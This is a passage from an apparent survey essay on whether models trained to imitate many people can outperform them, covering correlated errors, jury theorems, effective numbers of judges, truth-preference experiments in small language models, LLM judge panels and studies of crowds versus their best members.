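A model can also misjudge a source, or judge it correctly but fail to use that judgment. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) credits this distinction to a study by Ashkinaze and colleagues. Tests that put the source in the prompt help separate the two problems, although the models tested have had other training besides imitation.

*Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports that when texts in a prompt conflict, models clearly favor the source with the better reputation. But models find it harder to act on this preference consistently. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), researchers told models to ignore an unreliable source when summarizing two texts. When the other text came from Reuters, the unreliable one still influenced 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's summaries and 43% of Llama 3.3 70B's.

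Language models can give advice too much weight even when they are told exactly how reliable its source is. On a question with four options, advice from a source that is right 25% of the time should get no weight, and advice from a worse source should count against the option it names. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models moved substantially toward the advice of a predictor described as 25% reliable, and even toward that of one described as 0% reliable.

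Other models respond more sensibly, but they differ widely. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) attributed wrong answers to a source and varied the source's stated reliability. As the stated reliability rose from 20% to 90%, a measure of how often the model adopted the wrong answer rose from 1.3% to 58.6% for Gemma and from 2.6% to 20.3% for Claude. Qwen3-32B followed sources with low and high stated reliability about equally often.

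### One idealized reasoner behind many voices

A more ambitious hypothesis is that a large enough imitator would learn a single reasoner better than any of the people it imitates. In *What kinds of algorithms do multi human imitators learn*, Joar Skalse and a co-author list this among several possibilities. They call all of them speculative and say they spent less than an hour on the list. The possibilities differ in how much the model could improve with further training.

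| What the imitator learns | What further training could achieve |
|---|---|
| A separate model of each person or group | A slightly different person |
| A map of kinds of people, each with its own knowledge and abilities | Not easily anything superhuman |
| One idealized reasoner, plus a list of each group's limitations | Removing the limitations |
| A reasoner that knows what people know and works out what a given writer would say | Imitating a writer who knows everything |

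The case for the idealized reasoner is that it may be the most compact way to store what many people write. Suppose 100 groups each answer the same 1,000 questions, and each group gets 100 wrong. Storing every group's answers separately takes 100,000 entries. Storing the correct answers once, plus each group's mistakes, takes 11,000 entries (1,000 + 100 × 100).

But the shared list that needs the least storage contains the most common answers, which may not be correct. If 60 of the 100 groups believe the same myth, listing the truth requires 60 exceptions and listing the myth requires only 40, so compression produces a model of the consensus on that question.

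The hypothesis is more plausible where correct answers follow from a short rule. Many people make mistakes in long multiplication, but the correct method plus a few typical errors describes their answers more briefly than a full list would. A model that learned the method could solve problems that most of the people it imitates would get wrong. This is close to the idea that facts are usually the simplest explanation of what people write, a premise that Bengio and colleagues consider untested.

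The experiments give mixed support. Joshi and colleagues' network held both the true and the false answer, as a shared reasoner with limitations would. But when Karvonen raised chess networks' internal estimate of the players' skill, the larger one gained only about 20 rating points from a normal start. One might have expected a larger gain if the network contained a much stronger player.

There is a good argument that a model can at least use knowledge from many people. A large model has memorized more of Wikipedia and learned more programming languages than any person, and different prompts draw out different parts of this knowledge. It would be a remarkable coincidence if no prompt and no further training could ever draw out more than one person's share.

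However, a single prompt may not elicit everything the model has learned. The model might mention a drug interaction known mainly to veterinarians only when the prompt reads like a veterinary forum. A user who chose a suitable prompt for each question could still get answers that are better on average than any one person's, just as a model does when specialists write mostly about their own fields. A question that required both a veterinarian's and a chemist's knowledge would be harder, because the prompt that elicits one might suppress the other.

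## When demonstrators make the same mistakes

Suppose two large crowds answer a long list of yes-or-no questions, and every member of each crowd is right 60% of the time. In the first crowd, 60% of the members are right on each question, but which members are right varies, so the majority answer is always right. In the second crowd, everyone is right on the same 60% of the questions, so the majority answer is right only 60% of the time.

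A plain imitator of either crowd would score 60%. At a temperature near zero, an imitator of the scattered crowd would score 100%, while an imitator of the unanimous crowd would still only match its demonstrators at 60%. The difference depends on whether the members make their errors on the same questions, which their identical scores don't show.

A majority vote can do much worse than its average voter. If everyone is right on the same 22% of questions and 49% of people are right on each of the others, the average voter scores 60%, but the vote is right only 22% of the time. When voters average 60%, the vote can be right anywhere from just over 20% to 100% of the time.

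*Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) describes a less contrived case, in which all voters have the same chance of being right, but that chance varies at random from one decision to the next. If it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 20% and 100%, each voter is right 60% of the time, and the majority of a very large crowd is right 62.5% of the time, a gain of only 2.5 points.

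### How many independent judges a crowd is worth

For numerical estimates, a short calculation gives the cost of shared errors. Suppose $n$ people make estimates whose errors all have variance $\sigma^2$, and each pair of errors has correlation $\rho$. The error of their average then has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\big[1+(n-1)\rho\big].$$

The average of $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent estimates has variance $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent judges:

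$$n_{\text{eff}} \;=\; \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* traces this formula to Clemen and Winkler's *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985). At a correlation of 0.3, 100 judges are equivalent to about 3.3 independent ones. Adding more judges hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed $1/\rho$.

| Error correlation | 10 judges | 100 judges | Unlimited judges |
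|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | Unlimited |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Averaging removes only the part of the error that differs between people. Broomell and Budescu's model shows where the rest can come from. In the model, experts see the same cues, such as medical test results, and each expert's judgment is a weighted average of the cues plus some random noise. If all the experts weight the cues equally, the correlation between their judgments is $1/(1+\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the noiseless judgment. With $\delta=0.25$, the correlation is 0.8. Averaging many such experts removes the noise but leaves any error that comes from the cues themselves. (Clemen and Winkler's analysis needs the correlation between people's *errors*. Accurate judgments also correlate because they all follow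 the truth, so a high correlation between judgments doesn't always mean that errors are shared.)

The effective number is a poor predictor of how often a vote is right. For yes-or-no questions, the correlation between two people's errors depends on how much the share of people who are right varies from question to question. In the example where the vote is right 22% of the time, the correlation is 0.19. Suppose instead that 51% of people are right on 80% of the questions and 96% are right on the others. The average member again scores 60%, and the correlation is only slightly lower, at 0.14. The effective number can't exceed 5.4 in the first example and 7.4 in this one, yet here the vote of a large enough crowd is almost always right.

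### What jury theorems prove

The best-known argument for voting is a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that voters are right independently of one another, and that each has the same probability, above one half, of being right. Under these assumptions, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right, and that probability approaches 1 as their number grows (*Jury Theorems*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021).

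Voters can fail to be independent in this sense even if they vote in secret and never communicate. They may still rely on the same evidence, learn the same concepts and methods, or sit in the same hot and noisy room. Each of these common causes tends to make them right or wrong together.

One repair is to assume that voters are independent only once their common causes are held fixed. The theorem then holds again, but its competence condition is much harder to meet. Voters must now be right more than half the time whatever the common causes are, and they aren't when their shared evidence is misleading. Holding more causes fixed makes independence more plausible, but it also singles out the situations in which most people are wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the fundamental tension between independence and competence.

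Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, calculate what a majority achieves in such a case. The truth influences the evidence, and the evidence influences the votes. Each juror has a better than even chance of voting as an ideal observer of the same evidence would, but even the ideal observer is wrong when the evidence is misleading. Let $m$ be the probability that the evidence points to the truth, and $M_n$ the probability that most of $n$ jurors vote as the ideal observer would. If $m$ is the same for guilty and innocent defendants, and jurors read all evidence equally well, then

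$$P(\text{majority is right}) \;=\; m\,M_n + (1-m)(1-M_n).$$

As the jury grows, $M_n$ approaches 1 and the probability approaches $m$. Suppose the evidence points to the truth 90% of the time and each juror reads it correctly 70% of the time. A single juror is right 66% of the time, and a majority of 11 is right 84% of the time. Voting helps by correcting the jurors' misreadings, but no jury does better than 90% because the evidence itself is misleading the other 10% of the time.

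A unanimous vote is also weaker evidence than it seems. If guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, the odds that a unanimous verdict from 12 of these jurors is correct are about 9 to 1. The log-odds rule, which assumes independent errors, would give odds of about 2,900 to 1.

Voters can also depend on one another because some follow an opinion leader. Dietrich and List note that, in earlier models of this kind, a large majority still approaches certainty if the votes are not too highly correlated. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) gives a similar condition, that the average correlation can't grow too much. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) takes first steps toward translating a leader's influence into the usual measures of correlation.

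Even a very small correlation between voters can prevent a large crowd from doing better than a single voter. Suppose a leader and the voters are each right 60% of the time, and each voter copies the leader one time in five and otherwise decides independently. The correlation between two voters is only 0.04, because their votes are linked only when both copy. But when the leader is wrong, each voter has only a 48% chance of being right (80% of 60%), so the majority of a large crowd is almost always wrong too. The crowd's vote is therefore right about 60% of the time, the same as the leader's. If voters copied the leader only one time in ten, each would still have a 54% chance of being right when the leader was wrong, and a large crowd would almost always be right.

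A language model's training text could have opinion leaders of this sort, such as a textbook that many writers rely on. The model would then learn from thousands of authors who agree on some points because they relied on the same book.

### When copying looks like skill

Shared errors corrupt estimates of each person's reliability, because those estimates use agreement as evidence of skill. A learner that relies on them may therefore fail to give less weight to people who repeat errors.

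Take an expert who is right 90% of the time and two other people who are right 70% of the time. If all three made independent errors, the agreement formula would recover these figures. Now suppose that the two weaker people copy each other, so that they always give the same answer. They agree with each other on 100% of the questions, and each agrees with the expert on 66%. Twice the agreement rate minus one is then 1 for the copiers and 0.32 for either copier with the expert, so the formula gives

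$$2p_{\text{expert}}-1 \;=\; \sqrt{\frac{0.32\times0.32}{1}} \;=\; 0.32, \qquad 2p_{\text{copier}}-1 \;=\; \sqrt{\frac{0.32\times1}{0.32}} \;=\; 1.$$

This rates the expert at 66% and the copiers at 100%. The copiers therefore get unlimited weight, and the weighted vote repeats their answers, which are right 70% of the time. Following the expert alone would be right 90% of the time, and imitating all three equally would be right 77% of the time. In this case, a learner that models reliability does worse than one that ignores it.

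Collecting more answers wouldn't reveal the problem. Two people who are always right and a third who is right 66% of the time would produce the same pattern of agreement, so no analysis of these answers alone can distinguish the two situations. The Dawid-Skene loop makes the same mistake when it starts from a majority vote. The copiers win every vote, so the first round scores them at 100% and the expert at 66%, and later rounds leave those scores unchanged.

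The formula's estimates can be wrong even when the two weaker people's errors are only partly correlated. The next table shows these estimates and how often the resulting weighted vote is right.

| Correlation between the weaker pair's errors | Estimate for the expert | Estimate for each of the others | Accuracy of the weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 70% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 82% | 75% | 85% |
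| 0.3 | 75% | 82% | 82% |
| 1 | 66% | 100% | 70% |

At a correlation of 0.1, the formula still ranks the expert highest, but by too small a margin, and the others can now outvote the expert when they agree. Above about 0.19, it ranks the expert last.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) points out that methods for estimating error rates from agreement usually assume independent errors, and fail when the errors are shared. For the same reason, a language model could treat ten sites that repost one article as ten sources that confirm one another.

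### Random errors and a consistent false rule

The calculations so far treat every question separately. A neural network also learns patterns that connect questions. These patterns might help it find the truth in subjects like mathematics, where correct answers follow from a short rule. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Konstantin Krestnikov tested whether they help when correct and incorrect solutions are equally common.

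The main training set had 5,000 mathematics problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. In one version, the incorrect solution contained a random error, such as simplifying 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11. In the other, every incorrect solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule, such as expanding a(b + c) to ab + c. In a second training set, each problem appeared once, with either a correct or an incorrect solution.

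Krestnikov scored the trained models by the measure introduced earlier, the probability of the correct solution divided by the total probability of the correct and incorrect solutions. A model that copies the frequencies in the data would score 50%.

| Model size (parameters) | Main set, random errors | Main set, false rule | Second set, random errors | Second set, false rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
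| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% | 50.2% | 47.3% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% | 57.6% | 49.2% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% | 59.0% | 50.0% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% | 59.4% | 50.1% |

With random errors, the largest model gave the correct solution about nine percentage points more often than it appeared in the data. With a consistent false rule, no model favored the correct solution. The correct-solution shares slightly below half seem to occur because the false solutions are shorter, and they move closer to 50% when the solutions have equal length.

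Models with fewer than 86 million parameters showed no preference for correct solutions on the main set, even when the errors were random. Small models also spread probability over answers that never appeared in training, so their low scores don't mean they preferred false solutions. Even after training on similar problems with no false rule, the smallest model gave correct solutions only a 64% share.

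The difference was larger when the models wrote their own solutions at zero temperature. On 500 test problems, the largest model trained with random errors solved 52.8% correctly, and the one trained with the false rule solved 35.5%. Some of this gap arises because a model at zero temperature picks the most likely token at each step, which works like a vote, and random errors split the vote among many wrong answers. The correct answer can then win even if the model doesn't favor it for being correct.

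The false rule's influence also grows quickly as the rule becomes more common. Krestnikov varied the false rule's share of the training solutions in the second set and counted how often the smallest model gave the false solution a higher probability than the correct one.

| Share of training solutions that follow the false rule | How often the model prefers the false solution |
|---|---|
| 50% | 53% |
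| 60% | 72% |
| 70% | 85% |
| 80% | 90% |

When errors outnumber correct solutions, random errors do much less harm than shared ones. In a version with four different random errors for every correct solution, copying the frequencies would give the correct solution a probability of 20%, but the 86-million-parameter model gave it 36%. A vote on any of these problems would have been a five-way tie. The model could do better than a vote by using what correct solutions to different problems have in common.

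A similar test used Wikipedia paragraphs. When half the training paragraphs had consistent substitutions, such as "Japan" for every "France", the models preferred the original version in 46% to 49% of pairs, so a consistent falsehood was no easier to detect in ordinary prose.

#### Mistakes that a model can predict

Errors can also follow a pattern without following a single simple rule. In the experiment described earlier, where a learnable rule selected the false answer, that answer was the product of a multiplication plus one of ten fixed offsets. Krestnikov varied how hard it was to predict which offset a problem would get. The table shows the results for a model with 474 million parameters.

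| What determined the false answer | Correct answer's share |
|---|---|
| Chance | 54.9% |
| All the numbers in the problem, in a way the model never learned | 54.8% |
| The last digits of three numbers | 48.8% |
| The last digits of two numbers | 49.2% |
| The last digit of one number | 43.4% |

(The false answers in the top two rows came from a wider set than the ten offsets, so the fairest comparison is among the other three.)

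The easiest pattern to learn was the most harmful, though the training sets contained different problems, which may explain some of the difference. It is unclear whether the model had shifted toward the false answers or had only become less sure of the correct one. The correct answer still had 65% of the probability when compared with only the selected false answer.

Human errors are often predictable. Maia's success at predicting exact blunders shows that a chess position can partly determine which mistake people will make, and a learner can learn such a mistake as it would any other pattern.

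#### The claims that Krestnikov withdrew

An earlier version of the paper made the stronger claim that models favor the truth because it takes less information to store than falsehood. If so, making a false rule more complicated should shift more probability from it to the truth. Two experiments seemed to support this, but both compared the correct answer with only one false answer.

In one of them, replacing a single false rule with a mix of two raised the correct answer's win rate in comparisons from 47% to 79%. But its share of the probability across all the answers barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%, because the second rule only divided the false probability between two answers. In the other experiment, a false rule stored between 1 and 64 constants. The correct answer's share in the largest model was 55.6% with one constant and 51.3% with 64, so making the false rule more complicated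 did not help the correct answer.

Krestnikov therefore withdrew the claim that the preference for truth grows with the complexity of the falsehood. He also withdrew the claims that consistent errors drive the correct answer below an even share and that the preference for truth appears in models of every size.

The rule with one constant is an exception to the main finding, because the correct answer still had more than half the probability even though the errors followed a single consistent rule. The rule corrupted only the first multiplication in a solution and left the later steps correct, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation for the difference. So the experiments don't establish which consistent errors a model will resist.

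These results do weaken one hope for imitation, that a learner that looks for simple explanations will find the truth beneath people's mistakes. This seems to work modestly when the mistakes have no pattern, but popular myths are more like the false rule, since many people repeat the same one.

TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions that Joshi and colleagues used, provided early evidence of this problem in real language models. When Lin, Hilton and Evans introduced it in 2021, the best model they tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. As a model gets better at imitating popular text, it can also get better at reproducing popular myths. Current chatbots have had other training, and the questions have been public for years, so a high score today is weak evidence of what imitation alone would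 achieve.

### Language models that fail together

Demonstrators can also be programs, such as language models. Developers combine several models' answers or train new models on those answers, so it matters whether the original models make the same mistakes.

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5% right, and the weakest got 57.7%. The models' most common answer was right 84.3% of the time. If their errors had been independent and their individual scores the same, it would have been right more than 98% of the time.

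Among the models that got a question wrong, an average of 87% chose the same wrong option. Some of this overlap would happen by chance, since there were only three wrong options. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the correct answer, but that answer was often outvoted.

The majority vote beat 11 of the 15 models and scored almost 10 points above their average, so Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that voting does not help is too strong. The vote lost to the best model partly because every model had one vote, including several that were right less than 70% of the time. The researchers also say that no method could recover the correct answers without an answer key, but they tested only the plain vote. A method that identified the strongest model would have gained six points. There was less to gain from specialization, because the stronger models tended to lead in every area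 of law.

Faulty questions also caused some of the shared failures. Of the five questions that all 15 models missed, one was about a document that the models had not received. Another question, which only one model got right, had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Errors in the reference standard look the same as errors that all the models share.

Other researchers have used the effective number of judges to describe panels of language models that grade or label text.

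| Study | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| *SynthAVE* (2026) | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1% of the total. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In about half of the 51, the judges reported a contradiction where there was none.

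A panel with a low effective number can still be useful. In *SynthAVE*, which labels products for online shops, 21 judges, each a different combination of model and prompt, did better together than any one of them alone. The correlation between two judges' errors was 0.53 if they came from the same model family and 0.34 if they came from different families, so a new model family added more than a new prompt.

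Different families still share many errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that changing the model family, the style of the prompt or the random seed used in training did not eliminate them. Gorbett and colleagues show why a lower correlation may bring little benefit. Suppose two models wrongly accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$. They both accept the same false claim with probability

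$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept the same false claim 4% of the time. A correlation of 0.36 between their errors raises this to 9.8%, and lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces it only to 8.2%. Gorbett and colleagues found a similarly small effect when they used simple classifiers to read 15 models' judgments from the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, the correlation also fell, yet shared errors rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Choosing more accurate models would reduce both terms of the formula, the shared errors expected by chance and those added by correlation.

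Agreement between models is most informative when there are many ways to be wrong. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, compared two ways of choosing among 12 answers that one model gave to each problem. On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the model's own most common answer was right 36.7% of the time. The answer that a panel of four different models agreed on most was right 56.7% of the time, the highest score possible with the 12 answers per problem. A single model often repeats its own mistake, while different models tend to reach different wrong numbers.

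Liu also gives a formula for how often a panel will agree unanimously on a wrong answer. It depends on the models' average accuracy $a$, the correlation $\rho$ between their errors, and the probability $s$ that a model which is wrong gives the most tempting wrong answer. For $M$ models, the rate is

$$s^M\prod_{j=0}^{M-1}\frac{(1-a)k+j}{k+j}, \qquad k=\frac{1}{\rho}-1.$$

The product is the probability that every model is wrong, and $s^M$ is the probability that they then all choose the tempting answer. For four models with 60% accuracy and an error correlation of 0.3, the product is 11.6%. If half of all errors go to the tempting answer, the panel unanimously gives it on 0.7% of questions. If 90% do, the panel unanimously gives it on 7.6%.

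The panel never agreed unanimously on a wrong answer to the 2024 competition problems, but it did on 3.0% of the questions in GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and on 14.3% of those in MMLU-Pro, a broader test with ten options per question. Liu attributes the MMLU-Pro rate to the multiple-choice format, because models are more likely to pick the same wrong option than to write the same wrong number.

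## How often human groups beat their best member

How much a human group gains from pooling answers depends on how far its members' errors overlap, which has to be measured. Most of the research compares a group with its average member, who is easier to beat than its best. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, finds ample evidence that crowds are more accurate than their average member, but only some evidence that they are more accurate than their best members.

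For averaged estimates, beating the average member is a matter of arithmetic. Let $x_i$ be person $i$'s estimate, $\bar x$ the average of all $n$ estimates and $t$ the true value. Then

$$(\bar x-t)^2 \;=\; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (x_i-t)^2 \;-\; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (x_i-\bar x)^2.$$

The last term is the variance of the estimates, which can't be negative, so the squared error of the average estimate is never larger than the members' average squared error. The three people who guessed 90, 100 and 130 for a quantity of 105 had an average squared error of 292 and a variance of 289, so the squared error of their average guess was about 3. The formula doesn't compare the average with the best member, who can still be more accurate. If the true value had been 90, the first person would have been exactly right, and the average guess would have had a squared error of 278.

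Greater disagreement among a group's members usually comes with larger individual errors, so it doesn't necessarily make the group more accurate, even though the formula seems to suggest that it does. Reia and Fontanari (2020) examined a long-running survey of professional economic forecasters and found that the average forecast was less accurate when the forecasts varied more, probably because forecasters disagree most when the economy is hardest to predict.

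The gain over a typical person can be large or small. Individual physicians diagnosed 62.5% of a set of written cases correctly, while pooled lists from nine physicians reached 85.6%, according to Harvard's *Pooling doctors' diagnoses could improve accuracy*. The study itself, *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019), also found that groups of non-specialists beat individual specialists on cases in the specialists' own fields. This is a harder comparison, but it is still with a typical specialist, not the best one.

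*Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale* covered a wide range of topics and found a smaller advantage. On an average question, the crowd's answer ranked at about the 65th percentile of individual answers, so roughly a third of people did better. Who did better varied between questions, since even the best individuals sometimes did poorly. A crowd can therefore have the best overall score even if many of its members beat it on every question.

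### Choosing the best member before or after the test

The person with the top score on a test is usually lucky as well as good. Suppose 50 people answer 20 questions each, and each person has a 70% chance of getting any question right. The top score will average about 91%, but the person who got it will average 70% on the next 20 questions. If the group's combined answers scored 85% on both tests, the group would appear to lose to its best member on the first test, even though it is more accurate than every member.

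Of roughly 50 economists on a *Wall Street Journal* panel, Sung Won Sohn was the most accurate in the second half of 2005, but Sohn's forecasts of economic growth and inflation for the next six months ranked 34th and 32nd (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2012, *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*).

The usual remedy is to choose the best member on one set of questions and compare that person with the group on another. This removes the luck but tends to underestimate the best member, because a short record may lead to choosing the wrong person. On average, the true best member's score is below the top score in hindsight and at or above the score of the member chosen in advance. A group that beats the top scorer in hindsight has therefore done more than it needed to, while one that loses to a member chosen in advance has clearly fallen short of its best member.

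Mannes and colleagues chose in advance whose estimates to use. Their laboratory data were 40 sets of estimates from nearly 1,400 people, covering quantities such as temperatures and prices. They also used about 28,000 forecasts of six US economic indicators from 1969 to 2009. The table gives each strategy's error as a share of the average person's error.

| Strategy | Laboratory estimates | Economic forecasts |
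|---|---|---|
| Average everyone | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Follow whoever was best last time | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Follow whoever has the best record overall | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Average a few of the best from last time | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Average a few with the best records overall | 0.58 | 0.76 |

The last two rows combine results for groups of two to ten. Averaging everyone beat the person with the best overall record in 27 of the 40 laboratory datasets and for all six economic indicators. In the laboratory, longer records greatly improved the choice of best member, so even longer ones might have closed the gap with the average. The economists' longer records didn't help, which suggests that the differences between the economists were small or didn't last.

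A small group of good performers did about as well as the whole panel, or better. In the laboratory data, averaging the seven people with the best overall records was significantly better than averaging everyone. *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds* found that small groups chosen on past results also beat the large crowd in fantasy soccer, where people pick real players and score points for how well those players do. Many participants would also have done better by copying one person with a good record, so a single expert can be worth following when people really differ in skill.

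One of Mannes and colleagues' experiments shows how much the choice of benchmark matters. Eighty students earned money by relying on 11 economists' forecasts of a US interest rate over 24 half-year periods. In hindsight, averaging all 11 forecasts would have given a smaller error than relying on any one economist except the best three. But the students had to choose before each forecast, and only 16 of the 80 did better than they would have by averaging every time. The data can't show whether the three economists were better or just lucky.

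### Doctors of similar and different ability

Medical images allow a cleaner test, because many doctors can judge the same image and later evidence can establish who was right. In *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015) used 16,813 readings of 182 mammograms by 101 radiologists. They drew random groups of up to 15 and combined their votes in three ways. The first was a majority vote on whether to recall the patient for more tests. The second recalled the patient if the share of votes for recall reached a threshold, set halfway between the radiologists' average rates of correct and false recalls. The third added log-odds weights, which they estimated on half the mammograms and tested on the other half.

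All three methods were more accurate than the best radiologist in the group, and the weighted vote was slightly more accurate than the other two. Individual radiologists recalled 76.2% of women with cancer and 33.6% of women without it. Groups of five could raise the recall rate for women with cancer to 86.1% while keeping the rate for women without it about the same, or lower the rate for women without cancer to 22.6% while keeping the rate for women with it about the same. The gains leveled off at about nine radiologists.

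Each comparison was with the best member of a random group, so these results don't show that a group beat the best of all 101 radiologists. An imitator trained on everyone's readings would have to beat that radiologist to exceed its best demonstrator. It could still use the same voting rules. A perfect imitator's probability of "recall" equals the share of radiologists who would recall the patient, so a user could apply the voting threshold to that probability. Choosing a good threshold would require some cases with known outcomes.

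In a 2016 study, Kurvers and colleagues combined more than 20,000 diagnoses of breast and skin cancer by more than 140 doctors. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary, *Diagnoses*, a group outperformed its best member only if the members were similarly accurate. If their accuracy differed too much, following the best diagnostician was better. This held for groups of different sizes and for best members of different ability.

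Kurvers, de Zoete and colleagues (2018), in *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs*, measured how much difference is too much. Thirteen chiropractors and radiologists judged whether 300 X-rays of the lower back showed a serious abnormality, and 14 judged MRI scans. The researchers formed every possible group of three, chose the best member on 70% of the images and compared that person with a majority vote on the other 30%. They repeated this 500 times for each group. They scored accuracy with the index

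$$J \;=\; \text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1,$$

where sensitivity is the share of abnormal images that the rater correctly calls abnormal, and specificity is the share of normal images that the rater correctly calls normal. Guessing gives 0 and perfect judgment gives 1. The majority beat the best member when the three raters' scores differed by less than 0.17 on average, and lost when they differed by more.

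This is close to what the log-odds test predicts for independent errors. Suppose the best of three raters is right 80% of the time on both kinds of image, and the other two are right two thirds of the time. The best rater's odds of being right are 4, which equals the product of the other two raters' odds (2 × 2), so a majority vote is exactly as accurate as the best rater. The average difference in $J$ between pairs of these raters is 0.18. The match may be partly a coincidence, because the break-even difference depends on how good the best rater is.

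Kurvers and colleagues chose each group's best member in advance, so the groups that did worse than that member really were worse. In those groups, an imitator that always gave the most common answer would do worse than its best demonstrator, even with unlimited data.

### Weighting people by their record

If some members are much better than others, a group can give them more weight. However, weighting people by past accuracy, the obvious way to do this, can do worse than a plain average. *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* (Budescu and Chen, 2014) studied volunteers who estimated the probabilities of 104 events in politics, business and other fields. Its scores for forecasts run from 0 to 100, and always answering 50% earns 75. The plain average of the 420 most active forecasters scored 83.7, while an average weighted by their past scores got 77.4.

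Budescu and Chen explain that forecasts tend to be right or wrong together. On an easy event nearly everyone scores well, so a good record may only mean that someone agreed with the crowd. Their alternative is to measure how much each person improves the crowd:

$$C_j \;=\; \frac{1}{N_j}\sum_i \big(S_i-S_i^{-j}\big).$$

Here $S_i$ is the crowd's score on event $i$, $S_i^{-j}$ is its score without person $j$, and the sum covers the $N_j$ events that person $j$ forecast. People earn a high $C_j$ by being right when most others are wrong. Budescu and Chen dropped everyone with a negative $C_j$ and weighted the rest by $C_j$, which raised the crowd's score to 88.3. On 90 new events, the weighted average scored 87.9 and the plain average 83.6.

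The first test compared the method with the crowd's average, not directly with its best member. A second test, on professional forecasts of European inflation, comes closer to that comparison. A forecaster who always gave every outcome equal probability would score 57.2. The plain average scored 57.9, and the average of the top six contributors scored 62.6. Using only the top one or two did worse than the plain average, so relying on a single chosen expert again worked less well than averaging a small group. The same professionals' forecasts of economic growth scored below 57.2 however the researchers combined them, because pooling couldn't make up for what the forecasters didn't know.

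Language models show a similar pattern. Douven asked 15 of them for the probabilities of events from a prediction market, a site where people bet on outcomes. A simple weighted combination of their answers, fitted to 160 older questions, was more accurate on 94 newer ones than any single model. This is strong evidence for a test of this size, because the best model was identified in hindsight. The models' ranking was only moderately stable. Large commercial models led small ones by 35.8% on all questions but by only 8.9% on those settled after every model's training data ended, so some of the apparent experts had probably seen the answers.

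Both methods learn their weights from outcomes, which pure imitation can't do. A learner trained only on forecasts can detect that someone often disagrees with the crowd, but not whether that person was right. For the same reason, the doctor-weighting network of Guan and colleagues couldn't give a doctor more weight for being right when all the others were wrong.

### Why experts make the same mistakes

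Experts' judgments tend to be highly correlated. Broomell and Budescu cite studies that found correlations of 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting, 0.82 to 0.96 in economics and 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine. In another study they describe, 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast yearly advertising pages from the same five pieces of information, and their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60.

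These figures are for judgments, not errors, but we can roughly estimate the correlation between errors from the results of Mannes and colleagues. If the members of a large panel are equally accurate and each pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the average has a typical error $\sqrt\rho$ times as large as one member's. For the economists this ratio was 0.79, which implies a correlation of about 0.62. At that correlation, the average of the whole panel is less accurate than the average of two independent forecasters would be. The laboratory ratio of 0.63 implies a correlation of about 0.40, which makes the panel equivalent to about 2.5 independent judges. The true correlations are probably somewhat higher, because Mannes and colleagues calculated the ratio separately for each question, which gives a lot of weight to questions where the average happened to be almost exactly right.

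Experts' judgments correlate partly because experts share training, data and methods and read and discuss one another's work, but the most important factor in Broomell and Budescu's model is how strongly the available cues correlate with one another. Suppose two doctors rely on different blood tests whose results have a correlation of 0.8. Without any noise, the doctors' judgments will also have a correlation of 0.8, even though they use no common evidence. If both tests react to the same harmless condition, the doctors will raise the same false alarms. Training a model on people with different methods therefore doesn't ensure that their errors will cancel.

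#### Social influence

People also copy one another. Budescu and Chen cite a 2011 experiment by Lorenz and colleagues in which even mild social influence undermined the benefit of pooling in simple estimation tasks. The effect of this influence on a group depends on whose estimates people move toward.

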